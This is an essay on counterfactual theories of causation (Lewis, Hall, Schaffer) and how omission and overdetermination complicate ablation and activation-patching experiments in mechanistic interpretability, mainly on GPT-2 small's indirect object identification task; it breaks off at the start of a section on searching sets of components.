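# Can an Absence Cause a Model's Behavior? Omission and Overdetermination in Explaining Neural Networks

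## What it means to say that a model relies on a feature

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. They often conclude that "the model relies on F", where F may be a component, such as a single neuron, or a property of the input that a component tracks, such as the language of a text. The usual test is to remove F, run the model again and see whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the textbook rule that a component is necessary for a behavior if removing the component makes the behavior disappear.

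The rule rests on the theory that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, criticizes interpretability research for taking this theory for granted. Philosophers have known for decades that the theory misses a cause whenever something else would have produced the effect anyway, and that it counts absences as causes. If the plants would have lived with water, for example, then the lack of water caused their death. Both problems also arise in neural networks, which can have redundant parts and whose outputs can depend on what the input leaves out.

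### The dependence test

David Hume first stated the theory explicitly in 1748. In the Standard Ebooks text of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume defines a cause as an object that another object follows, where things like the second always follow things like the first. He then presents "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed" as a restatement, but the two definitions are not equivalent. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, which satisfies the first definition, but the storm would have come even if someone had smashed the barometer.

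Hume did not develop the counterfactual version further, and it went mostly unused until David Lewis built a theory on it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) defines Lewis's central notion as follows. An event E causally depends on a distinct event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events happened, Lewis's logic makes the first condition true automatically, so the test reduces to counterfactual dependence, meaning that E would not have happened had C not happened.

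Lewis compares possible worlds to decide whether such a conditional is true. Roughly, we take the world most like ours in which C does not happen and check whether E happens there. Two restrictions rule out spurious causes. First, C and E must be distinct, so writing "rr" does not count as a cause of writing "Larry". Second, we hold the past fixed until about the moment of C, rather than reasoning backwards that C's own causes must have been missing too. Otherwise, two effects of a common cause would count as causes of each other.

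Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. In the standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. Assassin A fires and kills him, and assassin B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds back. If A had not fired, B would have, so the death does not depend on A's taking aim, even though A killed the dictator. Lewis therefore defined causation by chains of dependence. A's bullet in mid-flight depends on A's having aimed, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then B has already given up. A single dependence counts as a chain, so dependence is sufficient for causation, but a longer chain can connect a cause to an effect that does not depend on it directly.

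### Three cases that trouble the test

Suppose two stones hit a bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to shatter it. If either stone had missed, the bottle would still have broken, so the breaking depends on the pair of throws but not on either one alone. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate at once and each is enough for the effect. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgment about such cases and that a theory of causation should not have to be tested against them.

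The philosopher Ned Hall made famous a case that is harder to set aside. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the effect and so prevents a backup from producing it. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle. But the breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, since Billy's stone was on its way. Chains of dependence do not help here either, because even once Suzy's stone was in mid-air, the bottle would have broken without it.

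One might try to rescue the test by describing the effect more precisely. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would have broken a moment later, so *that* breaking, at that time and in that manner, did depend on her throw. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because it yields far too many causes. For example, if a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of the death.

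In the third case, a gardener who should have watered the plants does not, and they die. There is no backup cause. The plants would have lived if the gardener had watered them, so the test counts the omission as a cause. Lewis later revised the theory to allow omissions as causes. But the plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so by the same test her omission caused their death just as much. Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept that result, restrict the test, or deny that absences cause anything.

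### A transformer as a set of equations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as the building up of a sum, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the sum, computes something and adds its result back in. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. The heads work in parallel, and each makes its own addition. After them comes an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. For the last position in the text, then,

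$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum (\text{head outputs}) + \sum (\text{MLP outputs}),$$

where $x_0$ is the list of numbers for the token itself. After rescaling $x_{\text{final}}$, the model multiplies it by a matrix and so obtains a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that this token comes next. The sum makes the components look like separate contributors, which is a little misleading: what a later head adds depends on the sum it reads, and therefore on the earlier heads.

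Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and for the property of the input that it represents, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a sentence. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the property its content. Deleting a neuron and deleting the word that activates it are different experiments and may give different results.

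Causal questions about such a system fit a framework that Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, use for causation in general. A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and each equation represents a separate mechanism that one could alter while leaving the rest alone. Their example is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would start. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equation is

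$$\text{Fire} = \max(\text{Lightning}, \text{Match}).$$

Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value. Setting Lightning to 0 leaves Fire = Match, so the forest still burns if someone lit the match. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so setting Fire to 0 by dousing the forest doesn't change whether lightning struck.

Each activation in a neural network is computed from earlier activations by a fixed equation that the weights specify completely. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) says that a model's computation graph is by definition the full causal graph from input to output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables exactly. Anyone with access to a network's weights can do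 both. To find out what would have happened without a given attention head, we replace the head's equation with a constant, keep every other equation and recompute. The computation upstream of the head stays the same, much as Lewis's rule about the past requires.

Because the network is deterministic, rerunning the same prompt with one equation overruled gives the counterfactual output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) holds that claims about what the output would have been for the same prompt under a different intervention remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a raw activation, but it is a good worry where F is a concept such as honesty, because someone then has to decide which activations to change to remove honesty and nothing else. Even for a single head, the experimenter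 must choose the constant, and Mueller and colleagues note that this choice strongly affects which components turn out to matter.

Knowing all of a model's equations is not enough to determine what caused what. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) illustrates this with the bottle. If the model contains only the two throws and an equation saying that the bottle shatters when either person throws, Suzy and Billy play symmetrical roles, and the model cannot distinguish stones that land together from a stone that lands first. The model also needs variables for whether each stone *hits* the intact bottle. Billy's throw is then 1 but his hit is 0, which distinguishes him from Suzy.

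### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one small task, indirect object identification. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (the wording used in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026), a model should continue with "Mary". The task goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It remains a benchmark because the answer is a single token and can be found in three steps: collect the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

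Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The mean difference was 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. For a single sentence, this difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, and its average probability among all possible next tokens was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures need not conflict, because the correct name can have a higher logit than the other name without having the highest logit of all tokens.

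A researcher might want to explain why the model output "Mary", why "Mary" beat "John", or why the logit difference was 3.56 and not 3.4. This choice matters a good deal for the dependence test. The exact logit difference is as finely described an effect as the bottle breaking at one particular moment, and nearly any change inside the network will shift it a little. Which of the two names wins is a coarser effect, and a component can push toward "Mary" without that outcome depending on it.

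The task also involves an omission, since "Mary" is the right answer partly because Mary's name does not occur a second time. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats her name, such as "Mary had a good day". The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the difference was 3.64, so adding text did not by itself cause the drop. On the prompts where a second "Mary" reverses the result, the original output depends on the absence of that word.

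### Four readings of "relies on"

A statement such as "GPT-2 small relies on this head to answer Mary" could mean any of four things.

- **Dependence:** without the head's contribution, the output on this prompt would have been different.
- **Sufficiency:** the head's contribution is enough for the output. This always means enough against some background. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it as the behavior's occurring when only the component is active, but in the test it recommends, which inserts the component's activation into a run on another input, the rest of the network is still running.
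- **Production:** the head was part of what brought about this output on this occasion, as Suzy's throw was part of what broke the bottle. Philosophers call this actual causation.
- **General role:** the head does this job across inputs. Halpern and Pearl separate the backward-looking question of what caused a particular event from the forward-looking question of what can influence what.

A unit with two inputs is enough to show that the readings differ. Let A and B be components that are either on (1) or off (0), and let Y be 1 when the model answers "Mary". In the blocking arrangement, A blocks B's signal when A is on, so the signal that gets through is $B' = \min(B, 1 - A)$, and $Y = \max(A, B')$.

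| Arrangement | Component | Y differs without it | Enough with the other off | Helped produce Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = max(A, B), only A on | A | yes | yes | yes |
| Y = max(A, B), both on | A | no | yes | yes, on most views |
| Y = min(A, B), both on | A | yes | no | yes, together with B |
| A blocks B, both on | A | no | yes | yes |
| A blocks B, both on | B | no | yes | no |

Wang and colleagues use the case where both components are on and either would be enough. With two identical circuits in place of A and B, they show that an explanation can reproduce a model's behavior while leaving out half of what the model uses. The blocked arrangement is a harder case for inferring causes from tests on single components, because A and B get the same results for dependence and sufficiency even though A produced the answer and B did nothing. They differ in the intermediate value B', which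 is 0, just as Billy's hit was 0. Researchers can inspect that value in a real network, but they have to think to look for it.

Another of Hall's examples, which Mueller discusses, suggests that something can start a chain of dependences that ends in an output without producing that output. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and ducking saves the hiker's life. Each step depends on the one before, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had not moved, and few people would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Mueller expects chains like this, in which the last step does not depend on the first, to be common in neural networks, where a component rarely influences the output through only one intermediate.

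The general role becomes distinct from the rest when there is more than one prompt. Keep $Y = \max(A, B)$ and suppose that A is on and does the same thing for every prompt, while B is on for nine prompts in ten. Removing A changes the answer only on the tenth, when B is off, so A's average effect is 0.1. This makes A's role look minor, though it never varied. A component that decided the answer on one prompt in ten and was inactive on the others would also score 0.1.

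Researchers switch freely between the readings in published work. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They call these gaps *potential* because the count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". In one pattern they describe, researchers show that a pathway is sufficient but present it as *the* mechanism, although other pathways might work equally well.

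Some papers define necessity and sufficiency explicitly. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a language with little training data, and necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a language with plenty. The paper adds that it does not mean necessity in the counterfactual sense. The two tests also use different languages, so passing both does not show that the features were both necessary and sufficient for any single answer.

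## How activation patching tests for dependence

Removing an attention head means choosing a replacement for its output, since later layers process whatever is in the residual stream. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run of the same model on a different input.

### The procedure

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that carry the information about the landmark, we

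1. run the model on both prompts and store each component's activation,
2. run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run,
3. let the later layers recompute from the altered value, and
4. measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".

Then we do the same for the next component.

If "Paris" is the answer we want to explain, the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean input and the Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one. The steps above put a clean activation into the corrupted run, which is denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Let $x$ be the clean input, $x'$ the corrupted one and $Y$ the output score, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Let $Y(x, M(x'))$ be the score when the model runs on $x$ but component $M$ has its activation from $x'$. Then

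$$\text{noising effect} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')),$$
$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x').$$

Noising tests whether the output depends on the component. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient, and its result depends heavily on the background, because every component that doesn't receive information from $M$ keeps its corrupted value. Neither tests production, because both compare only final outputs, which don't always distinguish a blocked component from the one that blocked it.

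Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that noising and denoising measure quantities that differ by an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. They also ranked all attention heads both ways. For GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A list of the most important heads is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which way the researchers patched.

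### What replaces the activation

In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's activation with a value chosen to remove the component's contribution. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common choices, each of which defines "without the component" differently.

| Ablation | Replacement | What "without the component" means |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | it adds nothing to the residual stream |
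| Mean | its average over the task's prompts | it adds the same average amount on every prompt |
| Resample | its value on another prompt, drawn at random | its output fits a different prompt |
| Counterfactual | its value on a version of the same prompt that lacks the relevant information | its output lacks that information but keeps most of the rest |
| Optimal | the constant that changes the model's output least, on average | its output says nothing about the prompt, and the other components do as well as they can |

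Although zero ablation looks like the literal absence of the component, zeros may be as unfamiliar to the later layers as any other value, because those layers were trained alongside a component that did write something. The mean has a similar problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that it may be an activation that no input produces.

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can damage the output in two ways. The first is deletion: the original activation carried information about the prompt, and that information is gone. The second, which they call spoofing, comes from the replacement itself. It may make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it may contradict what the other components convey, in a combination that never came up in training. Only deletion tells us what the component was contributing. Their proposal is to look for the constant $c$ that does the least damage:

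$$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(f_{M \leftarrow c}(x),\, f(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full model's output, $f_{M \leftarrow c}(x)$ is the output with component $M$ fixed at $c$, and $L$ measures how much the two differ. No formula gives $c^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less expected damage than the best constant, $c^*$. If we draw the replacement at random, its expected damage is an average of the damage done by each constant we might draw, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use replacements that don't depend on the prompt, so any damage they do beyond that of $c^*$ must be spoofing.

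On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this excess made up most of the damage under zero, resample and mean ablation. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. It did 89% as much damage as counterfactual ablation, which here replaced the names with random distinct ones. The ranking of components under optimal ablation was also the closest to the counterfactual ranking, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

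But I would not conclude from this that optimal ablation is the right way to test dependence in general. A head might add exactly the same vector on every prompt, and that vector might tip the model toward the correct answer. Optimal ablation and mean ablation would both replace the head's output with that same vector, so they would measure no damage, while zero ablation would show a large effect. The model's output depends on the vector the head adds but not on any information the head conveys about the prompt, and "relies on" could reasonably refer to either kind of dependence.

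The same ambiguity affects ordinary omissions. "If the gardener had not watered the plants" could describe a week in which nobody watered them or one in which a neighbor did. An ablation simulates an absence, and the replacement activation determines which absence the experiment tests.

### The corrupted prompt sets the contrast

One way to corrupt the earlier prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", is to use three different names, as in "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so that no name occurs twice. Another is to swap the two names, which still leaves one name occurring twice.

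Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied noising to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompt pairs of the first kind. Head L5H5 (layer 5, head 5, counting from zero) ranked second, and replacing its activation lowered the logit difference between the two names by 1.08. L5H5 is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it. In this task, induction heads help detect that a name has occurred before. The other three induction heads ranked 8th, 9th and 22nd. When the corrupted prompts only had the names swapped, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues originally published.

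The network was the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the comparison prompt. An induction head probably detects a repeated name in both the clean prompt and the swapped one, so much of its activation is the same in both runs, and replacing one value with the other changes little. A prompt with three different names has no repetition to detect, so patching from it removes that information.

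The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that causal claims in general have this structure. He proposed a contrastive account, in which C rather than C\* causes E rather than E\*. Roughly, the claim holds if E\* would have happened had C\* happened. Suppose a car crashes at 100 km/h, and would also have crashed at 110 but not at 50. Driving at 100 rather than 50 caused the crash, but driving at 100 rather than 110 did not. The question "Did the speed cause the crash?" therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the alternative speed.

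Noising fits this scheme closely. C is the component's activation on the clean input, and C\* is its activation on the corrupted one. The logit difference supplies the other contrast, "Mary" rather than "John". The two rankings use different values of C\*, so they do not contradict each other. L5H5 matters a lot when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, and much less when it repeats the other name instead. A researcher who tried only the swapped names and reported that GPT-2 does not rely on induction heads for this task would have been wrong, or at least would have left out the contrast that made the claim true.

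A decrease of 1.08 is also much smaller than the mean logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, so on a typical prompt the model would still prefer "Mary" after the patch. Only the strength of that preference depends on L5H5 alone.

Schaffer's account fits activation patching less well in one respect. His alternatives are things that could have happened, such as driving more slowly. A patched run combines one activation from the corrupted input with others from the clean input, and there may be no prompt that would produce this combination.

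### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies interventions that create activations outside the range that real inputs produce, which it calls divergent representations. An example shows why we should expect them. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, and on real inputs it always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes always contain the points made by mixing coordinates in this way.

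Grant and colleagues then checked three methods on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaces an activation with its reconstruction from learned features, and a third swaps a learned part of the activation. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed from each other in a baseline comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong. For instance, if the next weight matrix multiplies the unusual part of an activation by zero, that part cannot affect the output.

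But a divergent activation can also create a false cause. In their example, a layer's activation has four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, which feed three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network outputs "A" if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive. Real inputs of class A produce either (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate $u_1$ and $u_2$ respectively. Real inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three units. No real input activates $u_3$.

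Suppose a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero, the third unit becomes 0.5, and the answer changes to "A". The whole effect goes through the third unit, which plays no part in recognizing class A, even though the result makes it look as though the researcher has found the direction that makes the network recognize that class. If we move the patched activation to the nearest point on the line segment between the two real A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are zero and the effect disappears.

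The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal. At low values of the signal, the patched network outputs "A", as the researcher would expect. Between 0.75 and 1, it outputs "C", although a signal that weak would not produce "C" without the patch. Nobody can test every context, so success on one set of prompts does not rule out hidden damage.

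They partly address this by training the intervention to produce activations close to natural ones. On a synthetic task, this reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while more than 99% of interventions still gave the predicted output. They note that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers often want to replace less than a whole component, because a single attention head or MLP may represent several things at once. They can choose a direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) in the space of activations and replace only the part of the activation that lies along it. If $h$ is the current activation and $h'$ the one from the other run, the patched activation is

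$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v.$$

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023, in the first version of their paper, that such a patch can succeed by using a pathway that is normally dormant. They gave a network with three hidden units as an illustration. On input $x$ the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$0 \cdot H_1 + 2 \cdot H_2 + 1 \cdot H_3 = x.$$

The input affects the output only through $H_3$. $H_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and $H_2$ could change the output but is always zero.

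Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from $x' = 5$ along the direction halfway between $H_1$ and $H_2$. The patch adds 2 to each of them, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for $x' = 5$. The patch does this without changing $H_3$, by carrying variation in $H_1$ into $H_2$, which is otherwise never active. By the usual standard, we would still conclude that we had found where the network represents its input. Patching all of $H_1$ and $H_2$ instead gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the larger patch has no effect on the output.

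The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average decrease in the logit difference, where 0% means no effect and 100% means the model's preference for the correct name is gone.

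| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" is the part that the next relevant weights multiply by zero. In the residual stream, all three patches have roughly the same effect. In the MLP, patching the learned direction has a substantial effect, but patching the whole activation, which contains that direction, slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also found the pattern in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts like the landmarks above. Patching the learned directions changed the model's answer, but patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

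Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They point out that removing the disconnected part of a direction also weakens directions that are clearly correct. In the three-unit network, patching along $H_3$ gives 5, as it should, but patching without its disconnected part gives only 1.8. The objection to this test is fair, but it is less clear what the example shows about the test Makelov and colleagues ran, since according to the reply their code rescales the remaining part to length 1. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 for both $H_3$ and the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish them in a network this small.

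Wu and colleagues also think the experiments are weak. The MLP direction made the wrong name win in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A decrease in logit difference can also look large when behavior hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, so each direction may only make the model return one particular answer. These criticisms limit what we can conclude from the results about careful uses of the method, but they don't explain why part of the MLP's activation should have an effect that the whole lacks.

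In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular pieces and patch each piece in a separate run, the separate effects approximately sum to the effect of patching the entire activation. One piece can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest push the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the sum is exact. Patching the misleading direction raises the output by 4, patching the direction perpendicular to it within $H_1$ and $H_2$ lowers it by 4, and patching both together leaves it unchanged.

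Training tends to find such parts whenever it rewards a larger effect. In one movie-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a learned direction in the last activation before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. This patch moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to maximize the effect. A bigger effect from a learned direction is therefore not better evidence that the model uses that direction. They recommend patching the whole activation as a reference. This seems to me the most useful practical result of the dispute, because it takes one extra run and requires no agreement about what counts as an illusion.

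Makelov and colleagues recommended working in the residual stream, where a direction that affects the output cannot be dormant as $H_2$ is. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) relies partly on this advice to defend its own patches. It adds that its method looks for parts that vary independently, not for parts with a large effect. That second reason now looks stronger, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found spurious directions in the residual stream as well. Their examples combine two unrelated directions that are both active in normal use. In the language model Pythia-1B, they linked the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb, a rule no competent model of English follows, so that patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made the model favor "are" over "is".

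In their other case, a researcher might easily believe that Llama-3.1-8B has an internal variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. Sutter and colleagues trained a patch that behaves as if it controlled this variable. With the carry switched off, the model answers 81 for 27 + 64. They then removed the two dimensions that the patch used. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. So the patch was enough to control the answer, but the model barely depended on the dimensions that the patch used. Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence but not proof, since a model can sometimes compensate for what an ablation removes.

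## Two causes that are each enough

If ablating a component changes nothing, the component may do nothing for the task, or it and another component may each be enough to produce the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether a component that is enough for the answer, but not needed for it, is one of its causes. Their views affect how a researcher should describe the result.

### Each throw, or only the pair

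Suppose two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to shatter it. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each throw caused the shattering. On the rival view, which the dependence test supports, only the two throws together caused it.

Schaffer argues that we can use each rock as we use other causes. Someone who knows about only one of the rocks can predict that the window will break and later explain why it did. A court would not acquit one vandal because the other threw too. The philosopher Hugh Mellor held that prediction and explanation require a cause to make its effect more probable, which neither rock does if the other already makes the shattering certain. Schaffer replies with a case of preemption. If a vandal with a weak arm throws and so keeps a stronger one from throwing, the window is less likely to break, but if it does break,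 the weak throw is still the cause.

Another of Schaffer's arguments carries over better to neural networks. An unbroken process leads from each vandal's arm to the window, so both throws are causes. We already need to look at processes in other cases where dependence fails, such as Suzy and Billy's. Suzy's throw was the cause there because her stone completed its path to the bottle, while Billy's arrived too late. In a network, we can similarly check whether a head's output reaches a later component and whether that component uses it.

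Schaffer also asks those who say that only the pair of rocks is a cause what each rock did. If each did nothing, it is mysterious how two such rocks could break a window. If each supplied part of the force, that part was enough to break the window by itself, so it seems arbitrary not to call each rock a cause.

Lewis found intuition unclear on this question, although Schaffer lists him among those who take the pair together to be the cause on theoretical grounds. Swanson's *Indeterminacy in Causation* argues that for some pairs of events it is indeterminate whether one caused the other, and that this allows new ways of thinking about overdetermination.

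Suppose that a model still answers "Mary" when we ablate head A or head B alone, but not when we ablate both. On Schaffer's view, each head is a cause and so is the pair, and a researcher who ablated only one head at a time would miss all three. If only the pair is a cause, that researcher would correctly conclude that neither head is a cause, but would still miss the pair. On either view, the researcher needs to ablate both heads together. If there is no fact about which of these are causes, the researcher can report the three ablations without using the word "cause". The dispute therefore affects what to call the results more than which experiments to run.

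The philosopher Martin Bunzl denied that such cases exist. He argued that the glass would not have shattered in exactly the way it did without both rocks, so they were joint causes, as a match and oxygen are joint causes of a fire. Schaffer rejects this because, as Lewis argued, effects described that precisely have far too many causes. *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) also rejects the claim that every case of overdetermination is joint causation described too imprecisely.

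Schaffer points out that a single large rock can overdetermine the breaking of a window, because its eastern and western halves hit at once and each would have broken the window alone. Overdetermination may therefore be more common than it seems from how seldom two rocks land together. Likewise, ten columns may hold up a roof that needs only five. Neural networks could easily have this kind of surplus. In GPT-2 small, for example, the right name's logit exceeds the other name's by 3.56 on average, far more than it takes to rank the right name higher.

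### Measuring the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the difference between noising and denoising as

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

The pure indirect effect is what denoising measures. It is "pure" because everything that bypasses the component keeps its corrupted value. In a transformer something always does, since the residual stream carries earlier results past every head and MLP. With $Y(x, M(x'))$ again standing for the output on the clean input when $M$ has its corrupted activation, the interaction is

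$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x').$$

For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, A and B, that are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and we patch only A.

| Output | Noising effect | Pure indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(A, B) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average: (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For OR, corrupting A in the clean run has no effect because B is still on, but restoring A in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. For AND, corrupting A lowers the output from 1 to 0, but restoring it has no effect because B is still off. Only the average of the two effects gives A the same score for OR and AND.

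We can't tell from the OR row whether the two causes are symmetrical. When A blocks B, both components again score 0, 1 and −1, although B contributes nothing. A negative interaction can therefore be a sign of redundancy, but we can't use it to identify which kind.

On indirect object identification, one head in GPT-2 small comes close to the OR pattern and another to the AND pattern. L9H9, which copies the correct name to the output, is close to OR. It has a pure indirect effect of 2.58 logits but a noising effect of only 0.29, an interaction of about −2.28. The induction head L5H5 is close to AND, with a noising effect of 1.08 but a pure indirect effect of only 0.02, an interaction of about +1.06. Restoring L5H5 alone has little effect because the corrupted prompts repeat no name, so the heads it works with detect no repetition.

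Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what determines the size of the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the model's output over the region between the four runs. If the model's output is linear over that region, $\bar{H}$ and the interaction are both zero. If the two inputs are nearly alike, $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are small, and the interaction tends to be small too.

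This helps explain why the noising and denoising rankings of heads agree much better in some experiments than in others. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the correlation rises from 0.51 to 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swap the two names. The correlation was 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on a task where the model has to complete a date range with a later year, which is even lower than the 0.15 for GPT-2 medium.

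Choosing similar prompts reduces the interaction but doesn't remove redundancy. A redundant component that behaves the same way on both prompts has $\delta_M = 0$, so patching it changes nothing and the comparison provides no information about it.

### Searching sets of components

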